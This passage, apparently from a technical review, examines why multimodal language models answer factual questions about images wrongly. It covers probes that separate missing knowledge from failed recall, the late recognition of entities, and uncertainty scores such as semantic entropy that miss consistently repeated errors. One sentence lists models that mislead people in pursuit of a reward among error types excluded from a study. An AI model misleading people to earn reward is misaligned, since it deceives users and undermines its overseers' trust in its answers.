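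The score of 97.0 for degraded pictures is less impressive than it looks, because a probe can succeed by detecting the added blur and noise, which every picture in one class has and none in the other does. The researchers call this a controlled stress test and point out that it doesn't cover objects that are partly hidden, cropped or seen from an odd angle.

The last row matters most here because it concerns the difference between missing knowledge and failed recall. As printed, the best probe is less than 4 points above chance and about 1 point above the best uncertainty measure. The researchers call this a weak signal and do not claim that it reliably separates missing knowledge from failed recall.

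However, the printed chance level is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Unrecallable facts make up roughly three in ten of the cases in this comparison, so chance should be near 30 or near 70, depending on which class is positive, but the paper gives 49.8. For degraded pictures, the researchers balanced the two classes, so chance should be 50, but the paper gives 31.4. The two baseline figures may have been swapped. If so, the probe scored 53.5 against a chance level of about 31, which means hidden states separate unknown from unrecallable facts moderately well.

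This makes little difference to the result for the uncertainty measures, the best of which is 2.6 points above chance in both rows. Scores computed from the finished answer barely indicated whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to retrieve it.

Probes trained on PopVQA did worse on the species questions. PR-AUC fell to 84.9 for degraded pictures, 74.7 for recognition, 51.9 for right answers and 50.8 for telling unknown facts from unrecallable ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the signals about the image transfer better than those about facts. That seems doubtful for recognition, because the models recognised between 74 and 94% of the species, so a random ranking would score about as high as the probe or higher. Right answers made up at most about 28% of recognised species questions, so the probe's 51.9 is well above chance.

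Combining the four probes also worked better than training a single classifier to choose among the five outcomes (average PR-AUC of 49.2 against 41.2). The single classifier often confused the two kinds of factual failure with each other and with success.

### Choosing a remedy for each question

Vo and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question. If the probes predicted success, they kept the model's answer. Otherwise, OpenAI's GPT-5 provided one of four kinds of help and the original model tried again:

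- For a degraded picture, GPT-5 generated a clearer version.
- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 looked at the picture and supplied a name and a short description.
- For an unrecallable fact, the original model named the entity and GPT-5 put that name into the question, without adding any facts.
- For an unknown fact, GPT-5 received the question and the original model's name for the entity, and wrote one to three relevant facts.

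Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points for every combination of model and collection. Gemma's accuracy, for example, rose from 10% to 47% on the species questions and from 31% to 64% on PopVQA.

Much of this gain probably comes from GPT-5's knowledge rather than from the diagnosis. In most settings, the largest share of the gain came from questions that the probes had classed as unknown facts, and a fact relevant to the question will often contain the answer. The researchers do not report a run in which GPT-5 supplied facts for every question, or one that assigned the remedies at random, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from correct diagnosis and how much from added facts.

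Distinguishing facts the model never learned from facts it cannot recall may have contributed little, because supplying a fact repairs both kinds of error. A question wrongly sent to GPT-5 for facts leads to an unnecessary lookup but is still likely to be answered correctly. The opposite mistake matters, because rewriting the question does not help a model that never learned the fact. Diagnosis could also save money and protect answers that were already right. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that GPT-5 adds costs and errors of its own.

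The remedy for unrecallable facts is the most informative of the four, because GPT-5 adds no facts. This remedy also contributed to the gains, which is evidence that the model could produce some of the missing answers without being given new facts.

### Recognition that comes too late for recall

A model may recognise an entity and know the relevant fact but fail to connect them. Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA to study this. They showed each model a picture, asked it to name the subject, and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked for the same fact once with the entity's name and once with its picture. For instance, they asked "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and, with his photograph, who the spouse of the subject was.

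All five models did worse with the photograph. Accuracy fell from 45% to 28% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 66% to 53% for a LLaVA model with 34 billion parameters, and from 48% to 43% for Qwen2-VL. When the question asked for a spouse, parent, sibling or child, a common mistake was to give the subject's own name. In these cases the model had evidently identified the person but had not retrieved the relative.

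This naming test is much stricter than the yes-or-no check that Vo and colleagues used. Qwen2-VL named more entities than any other model in the study, but only 3,143 of the 15,395 in PopVQA, or about 20%. The four models in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* passed the yes-or-no check on 77 to 91% of PopVQA questions. The models and the selection of questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that models often pass the check for entities they could not have named. Vo and colleagues accept that a model may pass while representing the entity too coarsely to answer the question. In that case, including the name in the question gives the model information it lacked, and the "unrecallable fact" is really a failure of recognition.

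A language model processes its tokens through a stack of layers. To find out why the photograph makes recall harder, Cohen and colleagues replaced the hidden states of the image tokens partway up the stack with those from a different picture. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, a replacement as late as layer 14 made the model name the new subject every time, even when the basketball player LeBron James was swapped for the Spotify logo. The original subject prevailed only when the replacement came at about layer 20 or later. Information about who is in the picture therefore reaches the rest of the sequence after the middle of the stack, which leaves few layers in which to retrieve a fact.

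The idea has a precedent in text-only models. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) examined two-step questions, such as "Who was the mother of the transistor's inventor?" The model has to identify the inventor first, and by then it may have passed the layers that hold the fact about his mother. When the researchers fed a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model often produced the right answer.

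Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested the explanation on more models. They collected 15,000 factual questions about images from Wikipedia, discarded those where the model misidentified the entity, and compared answers based on the picture with answers based on text. Where a multimodal model had been built on a text-only one, the text-only model gave the second set of answers. Eleven of 14 models did worse from pictures, but the size of the gap varied a lot:

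| Model | Right from text | Right from the picture | Right from the picture, with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41% | 23% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30% | 19% | 18% |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36% | 31% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% |

Venhoff and colleagues trained probes at every layer to identify the object in a picture. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which have small gaps or none, they did well from the first layer. The researchers attribute this early success to training on far more image data.

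The researchers also tested this explanation causally. In text-only models, early-layer components called MLPs retrieve facts about a name. The researchers copied the output of these MLPs from the text-only model into the corresponding LLaVA model, using questions that only the text-only model had answered correctly. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, while copying the same output to random positions corrected 16%. The difference supports the explanation, although about two thirds of the errors remained.

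Reasoning before answering can get around the problem, because once the model has written the entity's name, the early layers can process it like any other text. Reasoning helped most models more when they worked from pictures than from text. Pixtral Large almost closed its 12-point gap with its text-only counterpart, but some of the gap remained because the counterpart also improved, to 72%. LLaVA-1.5 7B got slightly worse with reasoning.

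Late recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cohen and colleagues found that some models could identify certain entities from hidden states in the first few layers. The loss from using a picture was slightly larger for those entities, at about 18 points against 15 to 17 for the others, when it should have been smaller if late recognition were the only obstacle. They suggest that the information exists early on but does not reach the question tokens in time. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of text-only models, reviews similar evidence that later layers often fail to use a correctly retrieved intermediate answer.

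Late recognition also cannot easily explain the unrecallable facts that Vo and colleagues counted. Their four models included Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the two in which Venhoff and colleagues found early recognition and almost no loss. Yet unrecallable facts accounted for at least 13% of the questions for all four models, including these two.

The two results are compatible because they count different things. Venhoff and colleagues report a net difference, in which questions that a model gets right only from the picture offset those it gets right only from text. Vo and colleagues repeat only the questions a model got wrong, with the name added, so they count only changes from wrong to right. As with the steering check in *HACK*, some of these corrections would occur even if pictures caused no loss. Repeating the original question unchanged would show how many.

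Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, has a similar pattern. *GraphSeer* (2026) reports tests of it on two sets of 500 questions about photographs. The model named the entity for 35% and 47% of the questions, but answered only 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph. When the question named the entity, it answered 8% and 14% correctly. The model failed on most of these questions even with the name, so recall from images was evidently not its main problem on them.

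Models can find it harder to use their knowledge when a question is shown as an image of text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares the same questions in text and image form. When the text was shown as an image, one model, Ovis2.5-9B, lost only 1 point on questions about perception but nearly 16 on multimodal questions that required knowledge. Several recent models lost very little overall, so this weakness is not inherent in multimodal models.

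### Errors of reasoning

The tree of tests assumes that a question has one entity and one fact. Many real questions also require the model to combine several pieces of information. Experts who examine errors on such questions blame missing knowledge much less often.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) evaluated 11 models on seven medical tasks, most of them in text. Physicians traced 64 to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than gaps in knowledge. Some of the study's examples make this plausible. A model given published case reports left important events out of a patient's timeline and failed to mention a high lactate level, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. These details were in the reports, so the model didn't need to know them from training.

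*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports an even more lopsided split. Of 178 failures in reviews of British patients' medication, 25 were factual errors and 153 were failures to reason about the patient or the healthcare setting. The largest group, 51 cases, was overconfidence that led to premature action.

For images, the closest evidence comes from *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which tested multimodal models on difficult neurology cases with brain scans and patient histories. Neurologists sorted the wrong answers by cause and found more failures of reasoning than of perception.

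In the physicians' audit of medical hallucinations, missing knowledge could account for at most 36% of errors, while Vo and colleagues labelled 37 to 64% of all questions as unknown facts. The tasks explain much of the difference. A question about where a moth lives requires little reasoning, while a case history supplies many of the facts the model needs. The methods also differ. The physicians classified errors by judgement, and a written answer does not always show whether the model lacked a fact or misapplied it. Vo and colleagues repeated the question to the same model, but their scheme has no category for faulty reasoning. If a model recognises the entity and has the relevant facts but draws the wrong conclusion both times, they label the question an "unknown fact".

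## Uncertainty read from token probabilities and repeated answers

Most uncertainty scores use only a model's output: the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, the differences between repeated answers, or the model's assessment of its own answer. In tests by Khang Vo and colleagues, such scores barely separated facts a model lacked from facts it failed to recall. The formulas for these scores explain much of that failure, and also why some wrong answers look as certain as right ones.

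### Scores from a single answer

Token entropy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) come straight from the probabilities that the model computes at each step. For the token at position $l$, they are

$$H_l = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{NLL}_l = -\log p(y_l)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ given the picture, the question and the answer so far, and $y_l$ is the token the model picked. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while NLL depends only on the probability of the picked token. In the bridge example, the model gives "1937" a probability of 0.73 and "1932" the remaining 0.27. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.58 whichever year the model picks, while the NLL is 0.31 for "1937" and 1.31 for "1932". At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy of the same choice drops to 0.0005.

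For an answer of several tokens, researchers take the average or the maximum of the tokens' uncertainties. Averaging dilutes the uncertainty of a single date in a long sentence. The maximum picks out the most uncertain token, but that uncertainty may only reflect a choice of words. A model may give 1937 a high probability but split its probability between "It opened" and "The bridge opened", and both scores count that split as uncertainty.

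P(true) takes the model's verdict on its own answer. A program shows the model the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of A as a share of both options:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

Computing P(true) takes one more run of the model. Some researchers also show the model its other sampled answers, or solved examples, so values of P(true) from different studies are only loosely comparable.

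### Scores from repeated answers

Semantic entropy removes the variation in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe the standard procedure, which they tested on text-only models. The model answers the same question ten times at a temperature of 1. A second language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "1937" and "It opened in 1937" count as one answer. The score is the entropy of the clusters:

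$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{i} P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

$P(C_i)$ is cluster $i$'s share of the total probability of the sampled answers. A discrete version uses the share of answers in each cluster instead, so it needs no token probabilities.

Clusters are all or nothing, which can mislead. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. Semantic entropy treated these as rival answers, although both were right. Kernel language entropy (KLE), which Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, also developed on text-only models, uses degrees of similarity. It treats the answers as points in a network, with a stronger link $W_{ij}$ between answers that are closer in meaning. One version of the score is

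$$K \propto e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total link strength of each answer, and $t$ sets how far similarity spreads through the network. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$, scaled to sum to 1. The more the answers resemble each other, the larger the share held by one eigenvalue and the lower the entropy. Seifi and colleagues set the link strength to 2 if two answers imply each other, 1 if only one implies the other (as a full date implies the year) and 0 otherwise. Nikitin and colleagues prove that KLE generalises semantic entropy and can separate some sets of answers that semantic entropy scores the same.

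### Ten answers that agree

Suppose three models each answer the bridge question ten times, and the right year is 1937. The table gives the discrete semantic entropy and the KLE of their answers. The KLE is calculated with the settings Seifi and colleagues used, under which ten matching answers score 0.15 rather than 0.

| Model | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | "1937" ten times | 0 | 0.15 |
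| Steady and wrong | "1932" ten times | 0 | 0.15 |
| Scattered | "1932" three times; "1937" and "1935" twice each; "1928", "1931" and "1940" once each | 1.70 | 2.13 |

The scattered model's semantic entropy is $-(0.3\ln 0.3 + 2 \times 0.2\ln 0.2 + 3 \times 0.1\ln 0.1) = 1.70$. Either score would correctly mark this model as unreliable.

The two steady models have the same score, and no improvement to the formula can change that, because both scores depend only on which answers agree, or how closely. Replacing every "1937" with "1932" leaves all the answers in agreement, so any score that depends only on agreement stays the same. A threshold strict enough to reject the steady wrong answer also rejects the steady right one. Over many such pairs, AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because ties count as half. Weighting the clusters by token probability does not help, since a single cluster always has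 a share of 1.

Two real answers from the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B show the same tie. In *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, Tian and Shen (2026) asked the model who is on the cover of a Blink-182 album. It repeatedly answered that it was the band members, while the reference answer named the actress Janine Lindemulder. A detector based on semantic entropy put the chance of an error at 0.028, the same as for a correct answer about devices that measure television audiences. Tian and Shen's own method flagged the album error, but it used information from outside the ten answers, because it had learned from about a thousand questions with verified answers.

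### What semantic entropy was meant to catch

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude models that are consistently wrong because of errors in their training data, models that mislead in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

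Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.70 for P(true) and 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The errors counted here include wrong answers that a model gives consistently, so the researchers regard 0.79 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also take the result as evidence that confabulations made up a large part of the errors in models of that time.

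Farquhar and colleagues describe confabulations as errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but semantic entropy can't establish that cause. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Kim and colleagues would call that a semantic illusion, because the right answer does appear. Conversely, ten guesses of "St Mary" for the village church come from missing knowledge but have a semantic entropy of zero.

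### How common steady errors are

The argument about ties matters in practice only if models repeat their errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in text-only models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

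The researchers then tested detection on four models with 7 to 12 or 14 billion parameters, comparing each kind of error with correct answers. The table gives the AUROC range across models and datasets.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(true) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

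The result for semantic entropy follows largely from how the researchers chose these errors. They selected wrong answers that stayed consistent across repeated samples, then scored them by consistency at the same temperature. AUROC can even fall below 0.5, because some correct answers vary across samples and so look less certain than the selected errors.

Token probability could in principle distinguish a consistently repeated error from a consistently repeated correct answer, but it did little better than chance. P(true) remained somewhat useful, presumably because it depends on what the answer says and not just on how often it comes up. Probes on hidden states did better still, though they too lost accuracy on these errors. Different models seldom share a self-consistent error, so disagreement between models might help detect them. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those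 made by Qwen2.5 14B.

### More samples, higher temperatures and altered prompts

Sampling more answers can reveal disagreement that a smaller sample misses. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.95, ten samples all give that answer 60% of the time, but fifty do so only 8% of the time. However, a right answer with the same probability produces disagreement just as often. Extra samples estimate an answer's probability more precisely, so they help identify errors only to the extent that right answers are more probable than wrong ones.

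Common sampling settings also limit what extra samples can reveal. Farquhar et al. and Seifi et al. both used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% probability. If every token of a wrong answer has a probability above 0.9, the model will give that answer in every sample.

Seifi and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 samples with the Qwen models on part of their data. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose only from 0.66 to 0.68, while coverage at 20% risk rose from 18% to 27%. The extra samples helped somewhat but required 21 runs per question.

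A higher temperature has much the same weakness. With two possible answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds. This lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.81 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the order of the scores stays the same. With more than two possible answers, the order can change, but not necessarily for the better.

Temperature affects how many errors count as self-consistent. An answer with a probability of 0.9 against a single alternative would appear in all 15 samples 83% of the time at the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used, but only 21% of the time at 1. Some of their self-consistent errors would therefore not have been consistent under the usual settings for semantic entropy.

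Altering the question is more promising in principle, because a right answer might survive changes that a wrong one does not. Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, built a score for multimodal models on this idea. They blur the picture to five degrees, have a small language model reword the question five times with increasing freedom, and pair the blurs with the rewordings in order from mildest to strongest. The model answers all five versions, and the score is the entropy of the answers grouped by meaning. They classify the original answer as wrong if the entropy is above 1. With natural logarithms, that happens only when fewer than three of the five answers share a meaning.

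In tests on ten models and four benchmarks, repeatedly sampling answers with the image blurred and the question reworded classified more answers correctly as right or wrong than semantic entropy did. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 varied questions about images, classification accuracy was 72.5% with plain resampling, 74.3% with rewording alone, 77.1% with blurring alone and 82.1% with both.

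Those gains look fragile. The 82.1% fell to between 74.3 and 76.2% with slightly different blur, and to 73.4% with a rewording model of 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Six other changes that leave the picture's content intact, such as added noise or a different contrast, gave 71.6 to 74.3%. The standard error on 218 questions is about 3 points, so the gains may partly come from choosing settings that happened to suit this test. If the model gets most of the questions wrong, a fixed threshold can also make any method that produces more varied answers look better than it is.

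Seifi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from blurring the image or rewording the question. In their main comparison, VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy both had an average AUROC of 0.71 with ten samples. In a separate test on part of the data, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67 with blur, rewording or both, and 0.67 with plain resampling.

Rewording could still expose errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, but five rewordings are few. For the typical semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' text-only study, the right answer appeared on only 13 to 17% of rewordings, so all five would miss it 40 to 50% of the time. Some wrong answers, such as Llama 3's choice of tetracycline, don't change at all when the question is reworded. In those cases, the argument about ties also applies to the altered prompts.

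### Combining spread with probability

A score can escape the tie only by using something besides agreement. UMPIRE, which Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume*, propose, adds the model's own probabilities. It needs no second model to compare meanings. For each of $k$ sampled answers, it takes the model's final hidden state at the end of the answer and scales it to length 1. These vectors, called embeddings, form the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and the score is

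$$V = \frac{1}{2k}\log\det\left(\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \epsilon I\right) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1 - p_i)$$

The determinant measures the volume the vectors span, which is larger when the answers differ more in meaning. A small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite when answers coincide. The sum adds a penalty for answers with low probability $p_i$. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two parts and is set from the typical size of each on unlabelled questions.

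The volume term is the same for the two steady models in the bridge example, because ten identical answers have ten identical vectors and the determinant then depends only on $k$ and $\epsilon$. Any difference in the score must come from the probabilities. If "1932" has the same probability in one model as "1937" has in the other, UMPIRE also gives both models the same score. Token probability was a weak guide to self-consistent errors in Tan and colleagues' tests. Lau and colleagues state that they do not consider wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

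UMPIRE did well at detecting errors in general, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on five sets of image questions, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. It also led on two sets of audio questions (0.82 and 0.80, against 0.80 and 0.77) and one set of video questions (0.82 against 0.72). With LLaVA-1.5, its AUROC was 0.88 on VQAv2, which has ordinary questions about pictures, but 0.75 on OK-VQA, where the questions require knowledge from outside the picture. All three models in these tests are fairly small. Seifi and colleagues did not include UMPIRE in their comparison.

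### Twelve multimodal models compared

Seifi and colleagues ran the broadest test of these scores on questions about images. They tested twelve open InternVL and Qwen-VL models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and compared three families of methods: those based on confidence stated in the model's output, on token probabilities, and on repeated answers.

The researchers grouped five benchmarks by the length of the expected answer. The short-answer group contains MM-Vet and two sets of multiple-choice questions, ScienceQA (school science) and MMMU (college subjects). The full-sentence group contains 200 questions from FSVQA. The long-answer group contains LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet again, with an added instruction to answer MM-Vet's questions thoroughly. The models answered at a temperature of 0.1. Their accuracy averaged 62% for short answers, 69% for full sentences and 56% for long answers.

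Each cell below gives AUROC and then coverage at 20% risk, averaged over the models. "Runs" is the number of times the multimodal model has to run per question.

| Method | Runs | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option to answer "unknown" | 1 | 0.61, 22% | 0.67, 34% | 0.54, 0% |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58, 33% | 0.62, 39% | 0.61, 14% |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69, 45% | 0.72, 65% | 0.72, 36% |
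| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62, 32% | 0.60, 19% | 0.56, 8% |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75, 49% | 0.64, 47% | 0.57, 9% |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73, 47% | 0.64, 44% | 0.72, 30% |
| VL-Uncertainty, ten samples | 11 | 0.72, 48% | 0.61, 40% | 0.73, 31% |
| KLE, ten samples | 11 | 0.76, 51% | 0.68, 56% | 0.74, 33% |
| *Perfect ranking* | – | *1, 78%* | *1, 86%* | *1, 70%* |

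Stated confidence did poorly partly because models gave the maximum value in 81% of the replies that contained a readable number.

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the AUROC of token entropy on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. Getting the higher score generally requires a separate run at a temperature of 1. Rescaling the probabilities stored from the 0.1 run is not enough, because a different token early in the answer would have changed the probabilities of all the later ones.

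When answers are short, repeated answers often coincide. Even at a temperature of 1, ten answers formed an average of only 1.4 clusters on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU. Many questions therefore tied at a semantic entropy of zero, and KLE ranked them no better. In one ScienceQA example, a model gave the same wrong scientific name for a hawk every time, and both semantic entropy and KLE were at their minimum. Free-form answers on MM-Vet formed 5.6 clusters. KLE had an AUROC of 0.81 there, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, because it can still rank answers by how closely they resemble each other.

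MM-Vet provides the clearest evidence on answer length, because the researchers asked the same questions in both conditions and accuracy barely changed (55.4% with short answers and 54.6% with long ones). With long answers, the AUROC of token entropy at a temperature of 1 fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of P(true) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Uncertainty about a single token is weak evidence about a whole paragraph, but P(true) benefits because a longer answer gives the model more to judge. The multiple-choice format mattered less than length. When the researchers removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but token entropy, semantic entropy and KLE remained the three best scores.

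P(true) was the only score that clearly improved with model size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for those with 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. KLE stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and token entropy between 0.67 and 0.68. On long answers from the largest models, P(true) had an AUROC of 0.76 and coverage of 53%, compared with 0.72 and 48% for KLE. P(true) used two runs and KLE used eleven. This fits the argument about ties, because a larger model may be better at judging the content of an answer, while resampling still shows only whether the model would repeat it. The effect of size on KLE varied by model family. Its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77 with size in Qwen2-VL but fell from 0.73 to 0.68 in Qwen3-VL.

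Seifi and colleagues used these results to build a length-aware router, which uses maximum token entropy at a temperature of 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. Across all the benchmarks, it matched KLE's AUROC of 0.74 and had coverage of 48%, compared with 46% for KLE, with about a fifth of the computation. Adding a run in which the model could answer "unknown", and flagging the original answer if it did, raised AUROC to 0.79 but left coverage at 48%. This suggests that the extra run mostly caught errors on questions the system would have declined to answer anyway. The researchers designed the router after seeing results on the same benchmarks, so it may do less well elsewhere.

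They also tested one threshold per method, chosen on a small mixed sample and then left unchanged. KLE correctly classified 70% of answers as right or wrong, and the router with the "unknown" option 75%. Accepting every answer would have scored 61%, the models' average accuracy.

No method could answer as large a share of questions as the researchers think safe use requires, though they don't name a figure. Even with a loose limit of one wrong answer in five, the best single methods could answer only 51% of questions with short answers, 65% of those with sentence-length answers and 36% of those with long answers. These shares are between 52 and 76% of what a perfect ranking would allow. The researchers attribute the gap to confidently wrong answers that none of the scores ranks as uncertain.

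Coverage on short answers also varies widely by benchmark. For token entropy at a temperature of 1, the 49% average combines 95% on ScienceQA, where most models could answer every question without exceeding the limit, with 38% on MM-Vet and 15% on MMMU. The models answered 46% of the MMMU questions correctly, so a perfect ranking would have allowed coverage of about 57% there.

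## Missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and disagreement between models

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, so more knowledge or training could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, for instance when a question has several acceptable answers, and remains however much the model is trained. A score that measured only epistemic uncertainty would come close to a knowledge-level score, which is meant to show whether the model has the knowledge a question needs.

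The textbook way to separate the two kinds uses many models. Suppose that $M$ models fit the training data equally well, that model $m$ gives answer $y$ the probability $p_m(y)$, and that $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities. With $H$ for entropy,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

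The KL term measures how far each model's probabilities are from the average. If every model gives "1932" and "1937" a probability of 0.5 each, the total is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the models give "1932" a probability of 1 and the other half give "1937" a probability of 1, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

Training even one additional large model is expensive, so researchers use substitutes. These measure different things, and some researchers call "epistemic" what others call "aleatoric".

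### Scattered answers and uniform answers

Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, replace the many models with an answer key. If $C$ is the set of right answers and $P_C$ is their total probability, they define

$$H_{\text{epi}} = -P_C\log P_C - \sum_{i \notin C} p_i \log p_i \qquad\qquad H_{\text{ale}} = -\sum_{i \in C} \frac{p_i}{P_C}\log\frac{p_i}{P_C}$$

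The epistemic part treats all the right answers as one, and the aleatoric part measures how the model divides its probability among them. Total entropy is $H_{\text{epi}} + P_C H_{\text{ale}}$. The table applies these definitions to four invented cases.

| Picture and question | Model's answers | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street: "Name a vehicle in this picture." | "bus" 0.5, "bicycle" 0.5 (both right) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
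| An obscure beetle: "Which species is this?" | right name 0.5, wrong name 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A blurred medicine label: "How strong are these tablets?" | "10 mg" 0.5 (right), "70 mg" 0.5 (wrong) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| A village church: "Which saint is it named after?" | "St Mary" 0.9, "St Peter" 0.1 (both wrong) | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |

Semantic entropy would be the same for the first three cases, even though the model shown the street is not missing any knowledge. Scattered answers therefore don't always indicate ignorance.

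The blurred label is harder to classify. The formula counts the uncertainty as epistemic because only one answer is right, even though no training can restore a digit that the photograph doesn't show. Under the textbook definition, the uncertainty is aleatoric because well-trained models would all be split between the same two readings. Yet a model that knew the medicine was never sold in 70 mg tablets could still work out the strength. The uncertainty about the beetle seems to come from missing knowledge, unless the beetle is one of the species that entomologists can tell apart only by dissection. In that case, no amount of training would let a model name the species from a photograph.

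The church is the most troublesome case because the model gives the right saint no probability, yet its epistemic entropy is less than half that of the model that is half right about the beetle. If it answered "St Mary" every time, its epistemic entropy would be zero. Even when the right answers are known, this measure shows how divided a model is between its answers, not how much knowledge it lacks.

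### How the prompt shifts measured uncertainty

Liu and colleagues used their definitions to study prompt bias, the effect of arbitrary choices such as a question's wording or the order of its options. They built 2,000 questions from two collections of images with descriptions. Each question showed a picture with two true and two false descriptions, and the model had to pick a true one.

They first tested whether removing the bias improves error detection in GPT-4o. Compared with using a single prompt, averaging the model's probabilities over ten reworded prompts raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 on one collection and from 0.58 to 0.65 on the other. Repeating the same prompt ten times gave 0.72 and 0.60, so most of the gain came from the rewording, not the extra runs.

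They then compared single prompts with the average over altered prompts, for GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. Some alterations changed the text, and others changed the picture's shape or orientation or added noise. Both kinds of entropy shifted more on questions where the model's averaged confidence was low. On those questions, a single prompt was also more likely to understate epistemic entropy, but not aleatoric entropy. Compared with averaged answers, a score from one prompt may therefore overstate a model's certainty most on the questions where the model is least reliable.

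Part of this effect is arithmetic, because the entropy of averaged probabilities can't be lower than the average entropy for the individual prompts. Single prompts will therefore look overconfident on average for any model. The gap also can't grow much where the model is nearly certain of the right answers.

### Comparing one model with others

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, return to the idea of many models but use existing ones from different companies. All their tests used text questions, mostly with text-only models. The method has four steps:

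1. The model under test and $m$ other models each answer the question $n$ times.
2. A separate program turns each answer into a vector and measures the similarity $s$ of any two answers by the angle between their vectors.
3. The aleatoric score (AU) is the average dissimilarity among the tested model's own answers $r_k$. The total score (TU) is the average dissimilarity between its answers and those of the other models, $r^{(i)}_j$.
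4. The epistemic score (EU) is the difference between the two.

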